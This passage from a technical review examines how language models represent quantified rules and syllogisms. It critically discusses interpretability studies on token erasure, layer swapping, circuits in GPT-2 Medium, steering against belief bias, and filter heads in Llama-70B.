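Erasing a token can make it look more important than it is. A zero vector doesn't occur in normal processing, so later layers may fail because the input is strange rather than because information is missing. The sufficiency test is especially drastic, since it sets almost the whole prompt to zero.

The erased tokens include the first one, which is an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of the attention from other tokens. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports that, in GPT-2 small, tokens in the second half of a 40-token text gave the first position an average of 56% of their attention across layers 4 to 11. Because attention weights always sum to one, erasing the sink shifts this attention to other positions, and heads may then attend to the surviving full stops far more than they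 normally would.

The sink might also explain a puzzle in layer 7, where GPT-2 can answer from the full stops alone but not when only the question mark is missing. GPT-2 adds a constant to every query, and Ran-Milo and colleagues found that this constant matches the key of the first position especially well. If the question mark's vector is zero, its next query no longer depends on the prompt, and most of its attention may go to the sink. Erasing the first token too would leave more of that attention for the full stops. This is a guess, because Ran-Milo and colleagues studied GPT-2 before any fine-tuning on rules.

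Erasure can also make a part look less important than it is, because later components compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer caused another to compensate for part of the loss, even in models trained without random removals. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads, many of them in later layers, though the repair was imperfect. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP follows, so only the final rescaling of the vector could have caused it.

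Chauhan and colleagues say they ran both tests to allow for self-repair. This helps in part, because a sufficiency test can reveal a copy at the punctuation that compensation would hide in a necessity test. But it can't show whether the intact model uses that copy. Gemma may therefore normally use information from its full stops and switch to another source when they are missing.

### Exchanging layers

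Chauhan and colleagues also compared the two kinds of rule by exchanging the outputs of whole layers. For each pair of layers, they replaced one layer's output at every token with the other's, using only questions the model had answered correctly.

Replacing one layer's whole output with another's amounts to skipping or repeating layers. If the output of layer 4 replaces that of layer 6, layer 7 receives what layer 4 produced, so the model skips layers 5 and 6. If the output of layer 6 replaces that of layer 4, layer 5 receives what layer 6 produced, so layers 5 and 6 run twice.

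They report that layers have specific functions for conditional statements and can't replace each other, but are "more replaceable" for universal statements. They speculate that conditionals are harder for the models. The results might also support repeated use of the predicate, since layers that all did the same work would be interchangeable.

However, it is unclear how to read the results, because the text and the figure describe them differently. The text defines the measure as the correct answer's score with the original layer minus its score with the replacement, so a high value means damage. The figure's caption describes a correlation between layers, where a high value means little damage. The two descriptions lead to opposite conclusions from the same heatmap. The scale is labelled from 0.2 to 1.0, which fits a correlation better. The text and the figure are also inconsistent about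 which axis shows the replaced layer, and swapping the axes turns skipped layers into repeated ones.

Even if the caption is right, the layers may be replaceable only because the task needed little processing. If a model answers Unknown to every "all" question, selecting its correct answers would keep exactly the items for which Unknown is right, and many changes to the layers would leave that fixed answer unchanged.

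Models are also generally robust to such changes on ordinary text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, and swapping layers did less harm than deleting one. However, deleting or moving the first layer made every model's predictions collapse. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors.

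Reasoning seems to be more fragile than the prediction of ordinary text, which seldom requires applying a rule. According to Chauhan and colleagues, *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that swapping middle layers has little effect on general tasks but a larger effect on mathematics and logical reasoning. Greater robustness for "all" than for "if" could therefore mean that the "all" questions required less reasoning.

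### Do late layers go back to the rule?

If a model recomputed the link between "blue" and "nice" deep in the network, its late layers would have to read those words again. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) provides evidence on how late layers use earlier results, mainly from Llama 3.1 70B and, in most experiments, from ten school maths problems.

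Researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. In the second half of the model, skipping a layer had little effect on the layers after it, although these late layers still affected the output. They conclude that late layers work largely independently and refine the current prediction. When they skipped a late layer only at earlier tokens, predictions at later tokens barely changed.

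This does not rule out recomputation, because several late layers that each reconnected "blue" and "nice" separately would also be largely independent of one another. It also does not rule out late reading of a maintained predicate. What the late layers add at "nice" may be useless to other tokens, but the result of the early layers is still in the residual stream, where a late head could read it.

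They also tested late reading directly by replacing one token's vector with an average vector, which is less disruptive than a zero vector, and recording how much the answer changed at each layer. In an arithmetic example with Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered about equally up to the middle of the model and hardly at all afterwards. The results were less clear for an example that required two steps of factual reasoning, but replacements in the second half of the model again had little effect.

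If rules behave in the same way, this is evidence against both late recomputation and late reading of a maintained predicate, because both require late layers to read the rule's tokens. However, the researchers tested individual examples without quantified rules and erased one token at a time. If a predicate is available at both "nice" and the full stop, erasing only one of them may change nothing.

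*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) repeated the analysis on Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of layers that do more than refine the prediction stayed roughly constant across model sizes and did not grow with the difficulty of the task. This share is between 43% and 75% when measured by the point at which layers switch from removing features to strengthening them, but mostly between 75% and 97% when measured by how soon intermediate vectors yield something close to the final prediction. "The second half" therefore only roughly describes where refinement begins.

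*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that language models use most layers like an ensemble, averaging their similar estimates rather than building each result on the last. These layers could just as well be refining information that has already reached the final token, without reading the rule again, so the finding does not show that a model applies a predicate again in every layer.

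Curth and colleagues disagree with part of the earlier account. Their stories require two to ten relations, which let them control difficulty exactly, and every answer is a single token. They changed one relation in a story, then restored the original vector at one token and layer. If restoring the vector at the changed word brings back the original answer, either later tokens have not yet incorporated the change or the final token still gets information directly from that word. If the original answer returns when the vector is restored at the final token, all the relevant information has reached that token.

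In most of the pretrained models that Curth and colleagues examined this way, information left the original word earlier when the chain was longer. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 and Pythia models spread the computation over more layers for longer chains, and this effect was much stronger with full fine-tuning than with LoRA. Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues missed such differences because they averaged over many answer tokens and defined difficulty more loosely.

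The effect of a replacement can also depend on the words involved. In the same experiment, replacing the vector of "brother" with that of "uncle" worked much better than the reverse. The models attend more to "uncle", so by the time its vector is replaced, other tokens already hold information about it. A predicate curve could similarly depend on which adjectives the test uses.

The LoRA results are the most relevant to DeepSeek and Gemma. In Curth and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned with LoRA exchanged information between tokens over about the same range of layers as before. DeepSeek and Gemma would then probably keep whatever pattern they had learned from ordinary text. If that pattern resembles Llama's, where prompt tokens matter little after the middle layers, it would be surprising for them to use the predicate equally in every layer.

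## Tracing the circuit for syllogisms

Replacing or erasing a token's vector shows whether later layers still depend on it, but not which components do. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) looks for these components by tracing how attention heads in GPT-2 Medium complete the syllogism "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The representation of the predicate C stays at its own token in the second premise. A head in layer 11 modifies the vector there, and heads in layers 14 to 18 copy information from it to the end of the prompt.

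This is more consistent with the model maintaining the predicate than with moving or recomputing it. However, the interventions used to find the circuit (the small set of components behind the behaviour) never changed the quantifier, so the heads may only be matching repeated letters.

### The task and the two corruptions

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Kim and colleagues used it without any fine-tuning, because GPT-2 small did much worse at the task. The right completion is C and the main competitor is B. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token, and the logit difference measures how far C leads:

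δ = logit(C) − logit(B) = ln(P(C)/P(B))

If δ is 0.7, C is about twice as likely as B. The model counts as correct whenever δ is above zero. B would also be a true completion, since "all A are B" repeats the first premise. The task therefore tests whether the model gives the new conclusion a higher probability than the repeated premise.

The researchers used 90 prompts with different letters. They ran a corrupted version of each prompt and inserted activations from the original, one place at a time. This is an interchange intervention with the corrupted prompt as the base, but they measured the change in δ instead of counting answers. An activation with no effect scores zero, so baseline agreement isn't a problem.

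There were two kinds of corruption:

- **Middle term.** "All A are B. All Q are C. Therefore, all A are" no longer connects the premises, so C doesn't follow. An activation that restores C's lead must carry something about the repetition of B.
- **All terms.** Every letter changes, as in "All F are G. All G are H. Therefore, all F are", but δ still compares the original C and B. An activation that raises δ must carry information that favours C over B.

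### The circuit in layer order

The table numbers layers and heads from zero, so 11.10 is head 10 in layer 11.

| Layers | Heads | Token they write to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2 | second B | detect that B has occurred before |
| 9–12 | 9.9, 11.1, 12.1 | final "are" | copy B from the first premise |
| 11 | 11.10 | C | writes a signal against B |
| 14–18 | 14.14, 15.14, 18.12 | final "are" | copy from C |
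| 17 and 23 | 17.2, 23.10 | final "are" | favour B |
| 19 | 19.1 | final "are" | lowers B |

The four heads in layers 5 to 7 are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. At the second B, they attend to the full stop after the first B, which ends the first premise. Kim and colleagues think earlier heads have already written information about B at that full stop.

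The heads in layers 9 to 12 push towards the wrong answer. The prompt ends in "A are", and these heads copy B because it followed the previous "A are". (The paper calls the head in layer 11 both 11.1 and 11.11.) Kim and colleagues list this copying as the first stage of the circuit, although the induction heads come earlier.

Head 11.10 works against it. At C, the head attends most to the second B, which gets about 15% of its attention on average. The researchers multiplied the head's weights with the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, which shows how attending to each of the 26 letters would change the score of every letter. Attending to a letter mainly lowers that letter's own score. Tracing single paths showed that the head relies on the four induction heads.

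Three heads at the final "are" then attend to C and copy its information. At that token, effects that favour B appear from about layer 10, and B is ahead at first. Effects that favour C appear from about layer 14, and C then overtakes B.

### When the model reads the predicate

The three copying heads read C's token between roughly 60% and 80% of the way through the model. When all terms were corrupted, the strongest effects came from the letters' own tokens. This suggests that the full stop after C is not the main relay, although full stops seem to relay information about whole sentences in fine-tuned GPT-2 small. C therefore counts as maintained at least until layer 14, and partly until layer 18.

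Maintained doesn't mean unchanged. After layer 11, the vector at C represents something like "C, and not B".

Kim and colleagues' results predict that if one replaced this vector layer by layer, as Chauhan and colleagues did with "nice", the effect should decline late, lasting until about layer 13 and fading by layer 18. The results don't support the idea that a model uses a predicate equally in every layer.

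Head 19.1 comes closest to recomputation in the circuit. From the final token, it reads the second B, which head 11.10 read eight layers earlier, and again lowers B. So a late layer does return to a premise, but it reads the middle term there rather than the predicate.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to "All blue things are nice. Dave is blue. Is Dave nice?" GPT-2 Medium has to output the predicate, so some head must eventually move C to the last token, whereas a model that answers True or False needs only the result of a comparison. The syllogism is also only 15 tokens long, and Tigges and colleagues found that punctuation matters more when more text comes in between.

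### Removing the heads

To test the circuit as a whole, Kim and colleagues replaced attention heads' outputs with their averages. δ kept falling as they did this to more of the circuit's heads, working backwards from the last layer. They also averaged every head in the model and then restored only the circuit's heads, starting from the first layer, which fully restored δ. They conclude that the circuit is necessary and sufficient. The MLPs kept running in both tests, so the claim of sufficiency covers only the attention heads.

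The circuit passed both tests again with numbers instead of letters, and with wordings like "Each … is" instead of "All … are", so it doesn't depend on the exact words "all" and "are". This could be because the model represents both wordings as universal, or because the quantifier doesn't affect the circuit.

Replacing a head's output with its average over many prompts doesn't reliably show whether the circuit needs that head. If the prompts share a template, every prompt contains the word "all", so the average output of a head that attends to "all" would preserve most of what the head normally writes. The replacement could therefore have little effect even if the head is essential.

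### Fifteen valid forms

Kim and colleagues also tested the circuit on all 15 syllogisms that are valid whatever their terms stand for. Each has a traditional name, such as Barbara for the form with three "all" sentences. The next table shows the share of prompts in which GPT-2 Medium preferred C to B, and whether the circuit was necessary and sufficient.

| Form | Premises | Conclusion | Accuracy | Necessary | Sufficient |
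|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datisi | Some B are A. All B are C. | Some A are C. | 84% | yes | yes |
| Disamis | All B are A. Some B are C. | Some A are C. | 68% | yes | yes |
| Dimaris | All B are A. Some C are B. | Some A are C. | 68% | yes | yes |
| Barbara | All A are B. All B are C. | All A are C. | 67% | yes | yes |
| Celarent | All A are B. No B are C. | No A are C. | 59% | yes | no |
| Fresison | Some B are A. No C are B. | Some A are not C. | 53% | yes | no |
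| Ferison | Some B are A. No B are C. | Some A are not C. | 53% | yes | no |
| Darii | Some A are B. All B are C. | Some A are C. | 43% | yes | yes |
| Baroco | Some A are not B. All C are B. | Some A are not C. | 24% | no | no |
| Camenes | No B are A. All C are B. | No A are C. | 24% | no | no |
| Bocardo | All B are A. Some B are not C. | Some A are not C. | 22% | yes | no |
| Ferio | Some A are B. No B are C. | Some A are not C. | 18% | yes | no |
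| Festino | Some A are B. No C are B. | Some A are not C. | 9% | no | no |
| Cesare | All A are B. No C are B. | No A are C. | 8% | no | no |
| Camestres | No A are B. All C are B. | No A are C. | 4% | no | no |

Kim and colleagues stress that the circuit is necessary and sufficient in every form where the model's accuracy is at least 60%. They take this as evidence that models learn reasoning mechanisms that transfer between forms. But choosing between two letters at random would give 50% accuracy, so the model does only moderately well even in Barbara. In eight forms it usually prefers B.

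### Does the circuit represent "all"?

The accuracies depend heavily on word order, even where it makes no logical difference. "Some A are B" and "Some B are A" mean the same, so Darii and Datisi are the same argument, yet accuracy is 43% for one and 84% for the other. "No B are C" also means the same as "No C are B", but accuracy falls from 59% in Celarent to 8% in Cesare. Ferio, Festino, Ferison and Fresison are the same argument in different word orders, with accuracies from 9% to 53%.

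The circuit suggests why. Some first premises contain "A are B" or "A are not B", which gives the repeating heads something to copy. And in some second premises C comes before B, so head 11.10 can't bring information about the second B to C. Sorting the 15 forms by these two features gives the following average accuracies:

| | C after the second B | C before the second B |
|---|---|---|
| First premise links A to B in that order | 47% | 11% |
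| First premise links B to A | 57% | 48% |

Accuracy drops sharply where the model can copy B but cannot suppress it in the usual way. This result is calculated from published averages over a few forms with different quantifiers, not from a controlled experiment. It also doesn't explain why the circuit is sufficient for Dimaris even though C comes before the second B.

Quantifier words have some effect too. Barbara and Darii have the same order of letters, and differ only in that Darii has "some" where Barbara has "all" in the first premise and the conclusion, but accuracy drops from 67% on Barbara to 43% on Darii. Letter matching alone would not produce this drop, and neither would correct use of the quantifiers, because both arguments are valid.

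The study doesn't test invalid arguments. In each of the 15 forms, C is the only letter that has occurred just once before the answer, so a model that always chose the letter that had occurred once would score 100%. The obvious comparison would be "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are". The letters are in the same order as in Barbara, but C no longer follows. If δ stayed the same, the circuit would not depend on "all".

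In *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) object more broadly that a base model, which has learned only to predict text, may reach valid conclusions as a by-product of common text patterns. They cite induction heads and the mechanism by which GPT-2 suppresses a repeated name and outputs the other one. Kim and colleagues' circuit has versions of both. Chan and colleagues also warn that findings about base models may not hold for models trained to follow instructions.

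Kim and colleagues partly agree. They describe the circuit as error correction and say it differs from how human experts apply abstract rules. They also found almost the same activation patterns in a GPT-2 Medium model fine-tuned on argumentative texts, though such fine-tuning differs from training a model to follow instructions.

Whether the process counts as reasoning matters little for locating C but more for studying quantified predicates in general, because a model might store the predicate differently when it can't solve the task by matching letters.

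### Other models

Kim and colleagues ran the same analysis on other small models. The accuracies are for Barbara syllogisms written with letters, with real words in true premises, and with real words in false premises.

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 19% | 2% | 2% | no stable pattern |
| Pythia 160M | 0% | 12% | 21% | no stable pattern |
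| Pythia 410M | 99% | 40% | 51% | like GPT-2 Medium |
| Pythia 1B | 30% | 31% | 43% | like GPT-2 Medium |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 81% | 70% | like GPT-2 Medium |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 96% | 90% | suppression at the last token |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% | suppression at the last token |

In the Qwen models, the suppressing head works at the final "are", so the signal against B doesn't have to pass through C. Modifying the predicate's vector is therefore only one way to solve the task.

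The similarity between the other models is harder to judge. Pythia 1B has the pattern but usually gives the wrong answer, so the pattern alone doesn't ensure correct answers. The researchers also picked the suppressing head in each model by hand, which makes a match easier to find. Within the GPT-2 family, the contributions of individual heads became more complex as the models got larger.

### Real words and beliefs

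When a syllogism uses real words instead of the letters A, B and C, what the model learned about those words in training can affect its answer. Kim and colleagues compared true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", with false ones, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond". Removing the circuit lowered δ in both cases. Restoring only the circuit's heads was enough for true premises but not for false ones, which suggests that other heads contribute when the content is implausible.

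They also replaced only the subject, such as "men", which should not affect whether the model prefers "mortal" to "humans". With letters, δ changed by 0.00 on average, but with real words it fell by 0.66, about three times its original value, so on average the model preferred the wrong word. The effect varied a lot between prompts (±1.27).

Kim and colleagues attribute this to beliefs that interfere with the circuit. A simpler description is that nouns have associations that letters lack. "Men" may raise the score of "mortal" just because the words often occur together.

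Larger models show the effect in their verdicts. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked ten models to judge syllogisms as valid or invalid, using all 64 combinations of premises. They define the content effect from the accuracy on four groups of items:

CE = ½ [(valid, plausible − valid, implausible) + (invalid, implausible − invalid, plausible)]

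A conclusion is "plausible" if it is true in the real world. For Qwen2.5-32B, the belief bias is ½ [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)], or about 35 percentage points. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the bias fell to 10 points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 points to 1 in Qwen3-14B. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) also found a clear belief bias in most of the models it tested.

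Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They computed a validity direction by taking the average activation at the last token before a "valid" verdict and subtracting the average before an "invalid" one. They computed a truth direction the same way from "true" and "false" verdicts on single statements. In their two main models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 (1 means identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). Adding the truth direction could change a verdict on validity, and adding the validity direction could change a verdict on truth.

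Steering of this kind worked almost perfectly in late layers and hardly at all in early ones. This locates the verdict but not the predicate. A vector taken just before the answer may also represent the coming answer word as much as the judgement behind it. However, similarities with two unrelated yes-or-no tasks were much lower, so the overlap isn't just a general direction for positive answers.

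### Steering against content effects

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tried to reduce the bias by changing activations. Their probes recovered validity best in the third quarter of the layers, so they intervened there, at the last token of the prompt:

new x = x + α (mean x when correct − mean x when wrong)

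The number α sets the strength and direction of the steering. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose from 58% to 74%, and the content effect, measured slightly differently than in Bertolazzi and colleagues' work, fell from 44 to 6 points. In Gemma 2 9B, the content effect fell from 8 to 2 points, but accuracy also fell slightly. The researchers report results for the best α in a range that includes zero, so these results can't be worse than no steering on the combined measure used to choose α.

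Two models didn't benefit from a fixed α. Negative values improved their accuracy on valid arguments and positive values improved it on invalid ones, as one would expect if the vector mostly pushes the model towards one verdict. The researchers therefore let α depend on the argument. They compared the model's activation on each argument with stored activations of labelled examples, and chose α by a majority vote among the nearest ones. Accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B rose from 78% to 93%.

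This result is impressive, but the vote has in effect already judged the argument before the steering begins. The result shows that the model's activations contain information about validity that its answers don't fully reflect, much as probes in other studies recover answers that models get wrong. It is weaker evidence that steering improves reasoning. When the researchers applied their fixed vectors to ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several rules, accuracy rose from 50% to 54% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 54% to 56% in Qwen2.5 7B, but fell from 62% to 52% in Gemma 2 9B.

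### Quantifier words in behaviour

Behavioural tests can at least show whether changing a quantifier changes the output. An early debate concerned "few" and "most". Michaelov and Bergen concluded in 2022 that larger models understand "few" less well. They expected a model that understands "few" to assign a higher probability to an unusual word like "oil" than to "mail" after "Few postmen carry".

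Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, removed the quantifiers and got almost the same curves. So the test had mostly measured how strongly models prefer typical words, which is the same kind of problem as baseline agreement.

Gupta instead kept the final word fixed and compared its probability after "few" and "most". In the largest model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the probability shifted in the expected direction in only about 61% of cases. When Gupta also compared sentences with and without a quantifier, larger models did better on "few" but worse on "most". These results come from models that are several years old and are mainly useful as a warning about method.

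Sentences with two quantifiers are harder. "Every child climbed a tree" can mean that each child climbed some tree (surface scope, which follows the order of the words) or that all the children climbed the same one (inverse scope). In *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, Fang, Li and Cong (2025) gave seven models a story that fits one reading, then measured how surprising the sentence was.

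For "every … a" sentences in English, six of the seven models significantly preferred surface scope, as people do. For "a … every" sentences, such as "A child climbed every tree", four significantly preferred inverse scope, unlike people, and the other three showed no clear preference.

Fang and colleagues describe the second result as unexpected, but in both cases the models favour the reading in which "every" applies first, with different trees for different children or different children for different trees. They may favour "every" over "a" regardless of word order, or simply treat such stories as a better lead-in to the sentence. The models were also small, ranging from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama with 7 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

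Newer evidence comes from SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions. For Task 11 in 2026, entrants had to build systems that judge syllogisms by form rather than content. The syllogisms used varied wording, such as "Not all canines are aquatic creatures known as fish".

Several teams separated an argument's logical form from its content. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) extracted each argument's quantifiers and the order of its terms, looked up the form in a table of 24 valid forms, and got a perfect score on the English validity task. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also reduced arguments to an abstract structure. In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) still used a language model to judge validity, but fine-tuned it on examples with placeholders instead of real terms, and reached 96% accuracy.

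Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tested the steps separately with Qwen3 4B. On their validation data, the model judged 84% of arguments correctly by itself. Accuracy was 96% when the model only translated each sentence into a formula and a theorem prover judged the argument, but 79% when the model also had to judge the formulas. So this small model is good at identifying quantifiers and noticeably worse at drawing conclusions from them.

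Most of the remaining errors came from wrong labels or ambiguous wording. For example, in "Something that is a living organism is a mammal", "something" means "some" in the dataset, but the system treated it as "every".

Kartáč and colleagues also question the competition's measure of content effects. With only 191 test items, an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would still show an effect of about 2.3 points by chance. Only four submissions to the English task had an effect clearly larger than chance would produce.

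### How specific is such a circuit?

Even if the heads in Kim and colleagues' circuit are needed for syllogisms, they might also be needed for nearly everything else. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks, using six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions, in five models. They extracted a circuit of heads and MLPs for each task and removed it. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second extraction method, the difference was 5.4 points.

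Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29 and 27 points. But they varied from one example to the next. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

It's unclear how far this applies to the syllogism circuit, which consists only of attention heads. Li and Subramani examined Llama 3.2 3B more closely and found that 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLPs. Addition was also an exception to the general pattern, because removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition but 25% on other tasks.

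One reply is that we should expect a model that generalises to reuse heads. Li and Subramani mention this possibility, along with an earlier finding by Merullo and colleagues that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, the task with two names and one about coloured objects, share 78% of their heads. On this view, a head that suppresses repeated terms is interesting because it works in many contexts. Li and Subramani answer that overlap alone doesn't show whether tasks share a method or only the parts that every task needs.

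Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, raises a different doubt, about inferring a head's role from where it attends. Three models with about a billion active parameters all solve the task with two names, but removing the same type of head has very different effects:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 points | +6 points | +26 points |
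| Attend to the name to suppress | −33 points | −32 points | +1 point |
| Attend to the name to output | +7 points | −17 points | −18 points |

In Pythia, the heads that attend to the right name appear to produce the answer, but the model does slightly better without them. This is less of a problem for Kim and colleagues, who found their heads mainly by patching and used attention patterns to interpret them. But the Pythia result weakens their claim that model families share a common mechanism.

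Xu's controls also show that some circuits are specific. Removing five random heads from the same layers of OLMoE lowered the score by only 0.5 points on average, compared with 18 points for removing the heads that attend to the name the model should output. Kim and colleagues report no such control. It would be easy to add, as would a test of whether removing head 11.10 does as much damage in texts that repeat a word but contain no quantifier.

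## Moving a predicate from one prompt to another

The heads in the syllogism circuit may only be matching repeated letters. If a model represents a condition such as "is a fruit" in a general form, researchers should be able to move that representation to another prompt and have the model apply it to different items. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-70B in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. A small group of attention heads encodes the condition at the end of the prompt, and moving it to another prompt usually makes the model pick the matching item from the new list.

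If the question comes before the list, the model mostly marks each item as it reads it and retrieves the mark later instead. Comparing the two orders comes closer than any other experiment on predicates to showing whether a model stores a result or computes it late. However, the tasks are searches through lists, and none involves a statement about "all".

### A condition in a query

In a typical prompt, the options are Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone and Pen, followed by "Find the fruit in the options presented above" and "Answer:". Llama-70B should continue with "Peach".

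Sen Sharma and colleagues divide the task into three stages, named after operations in programming:

- Map: the model adds what it knows to each item's vector, such as that a peach is a fruit.
- Filter: attention heads pick out the items that meet the condition.
- Reduce: the model turns the selection into the kind of answer requested, such as a word or a number.

The heads in the middle stage are called filter heads. In a filter head, the last token's query represents the condition, and each item's key represents that item's properties. With "find the fruit", the query at the final colon matches the key of "Peach" much better than the key of "Bus".

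To test this, the researchers moved queries between prompts. In one example, the source prompt lists Cherry, Knife, Pants and Ambulance and asks for the fruit. The destination prompt lists Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter and Phone and asks for the vehicle. The procedure is:

1. Run the source prompt and save the head's query at the last token.
2. Run the destination prompt. The head attends to "Scooter".
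3. Run the destination prompt again with the saved query in place of the head's own, leaving all the keys and values unchanged.

In the last run, head 19 in layer 35 attends to "Peach". This interchange intervention replaces only one head's query, which is much smaller than a whole activation and affects only where that head attends.

### Selecting the heads

Replacing the query of one head was often too weak to change the answer. Other filter heads still had the old condition, and later components could compensate. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore learned a mask that selects a group of heads:

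new q = m · q_source + (1 − m) · q_destination

Here m is 1 for a selected head and 0 for any other. They trained the mask on 1,024 examples to minimise

loss = −logit(target) + average logit(other items) + λ Σ m

The target is the item in the destination list that meets the source prompt's condition, "Peach" in the example. The last term penalises large groups of heads, and λ = 0.02 worked best. The mask selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total, mostly in the middle of the model's 80 layers.

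As with subspace patching, selecting heads for their effect on the output risks finding heads that can change the answer but normally don't help produce it. Two other results make this less likely. The selected heads together attend to the matching items in unaltered runs, even though the training did not use attention patterns. Removing these heads also greatly harms the model's performance.

### The causality score

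A replacement succeeds if the model then scores the target higher than any other item in the destination list. The causality score is the share of replacements that succeed, much like interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

They used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, and made sure the source answer, the destination answer and the target were all different, so that a replacement with no effect would score zero. Replacing the queries of 79 random heads scored zero.

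The next table shows the scores for heads selected only on types of object, with the question placed after the list. The researchers repeated the main experiments in Gemma-27B, a smaller model from Google.

| Condition | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| Landmark's country | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 |
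| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 | 0.018 |

These scores depend on two refinements. The researchers replaced the queries at the last two tokens, because the model may start filtering before the final colon. Replacing them at the last token alone gave 0.819 for objects in Llama. They also averaged each source query over versions of the prompt with the answer in different places, which raised scores by 7 to 10 points. Without averaging, the model sometimes selected the item in the same position as the source answer, so the queries carry some information about position as well as the condition.

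The low scores for nationality may come partly from the items. A query for "is from China" can't match the key for "Jet Li" if that key doesn't yet contain his nationality. When the prompt began with "Recall the nationality of these people", the score in Llama rose from 0.504 to 0.625. Rhymes seem to require a different mechanism, since the scores cover only questions the model got right.

The condition doesn't depend on the language of the prompt. In Gemma-27B, queries from English prompts worked in 78% to 85% of Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai prompts. Smaller models have similar heads, which score 0.826 for objects in Llama-8B and 0.856 in Gemma-9B, but even these models are several times larger than those in Chauhan and colleagues' experiments.

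### Condition or answer?

A query from a "find the fruit" prompt might represent the answer, "Cherry", instead of the condition, and it would still match "Peach" better than "Watch" because cherries and peaches are similar. Sen Sharma and colleagues checked this with source lists that contained no matching item. The score was still 0.80, so the query doesn't need a particular answer from the source list. It might represent a typical fruit instead of a rule for what counts as one, but that would still be general information about fruit.

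In another experiment, the researchers moved the "fruit" query into the new prompt and also swapped the keys of "Peach" and an unrelated item, such as "Watch". If the query selects items by their keys, the model should answer "Watch", which meets neither prompt's condition. It chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases, a score of 0.783. This is good evidence that the heads match a condition in the query with properties in the keys.

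Conditions can also be combined. The researchers added the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" and moved the sum into a list where only one item was either. The model chose that item in 65% of cases. Part of the explanation is simple algebra:

(q₁ + q₂) · k = q₁ · k + q₂ · k

An item that strongly matches one condition gets a high total even if it doesn't match the other. If half the targets met each condition, a sum that preserved only one condition would succeed about half the time at best. A score of 65% therefore suggests that the sum preserves both conditions, though less reliably than one alone. But the sum isn't quite a logical "or", because an item that met both conditions would tend to score higher than an item that met only one.

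### Removing the filter heads

The researchers removed a head by making it attend only to the first position of the prompt when it ran at the last token. They selected heads separately for each task and compared the effect of removing them with that of removing random heads. The model answered every test question correctly before they removed any heads.

| Task | Heads removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
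|---|---|---|---|
| Find the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give the letter of the matching item | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Find the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Find the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The heads are clearly necessary for the four selection tasks. The 0.4% in multiple choice is lower than guessing among the options would give, so removing the heads probably also interferes with the form of the answer.

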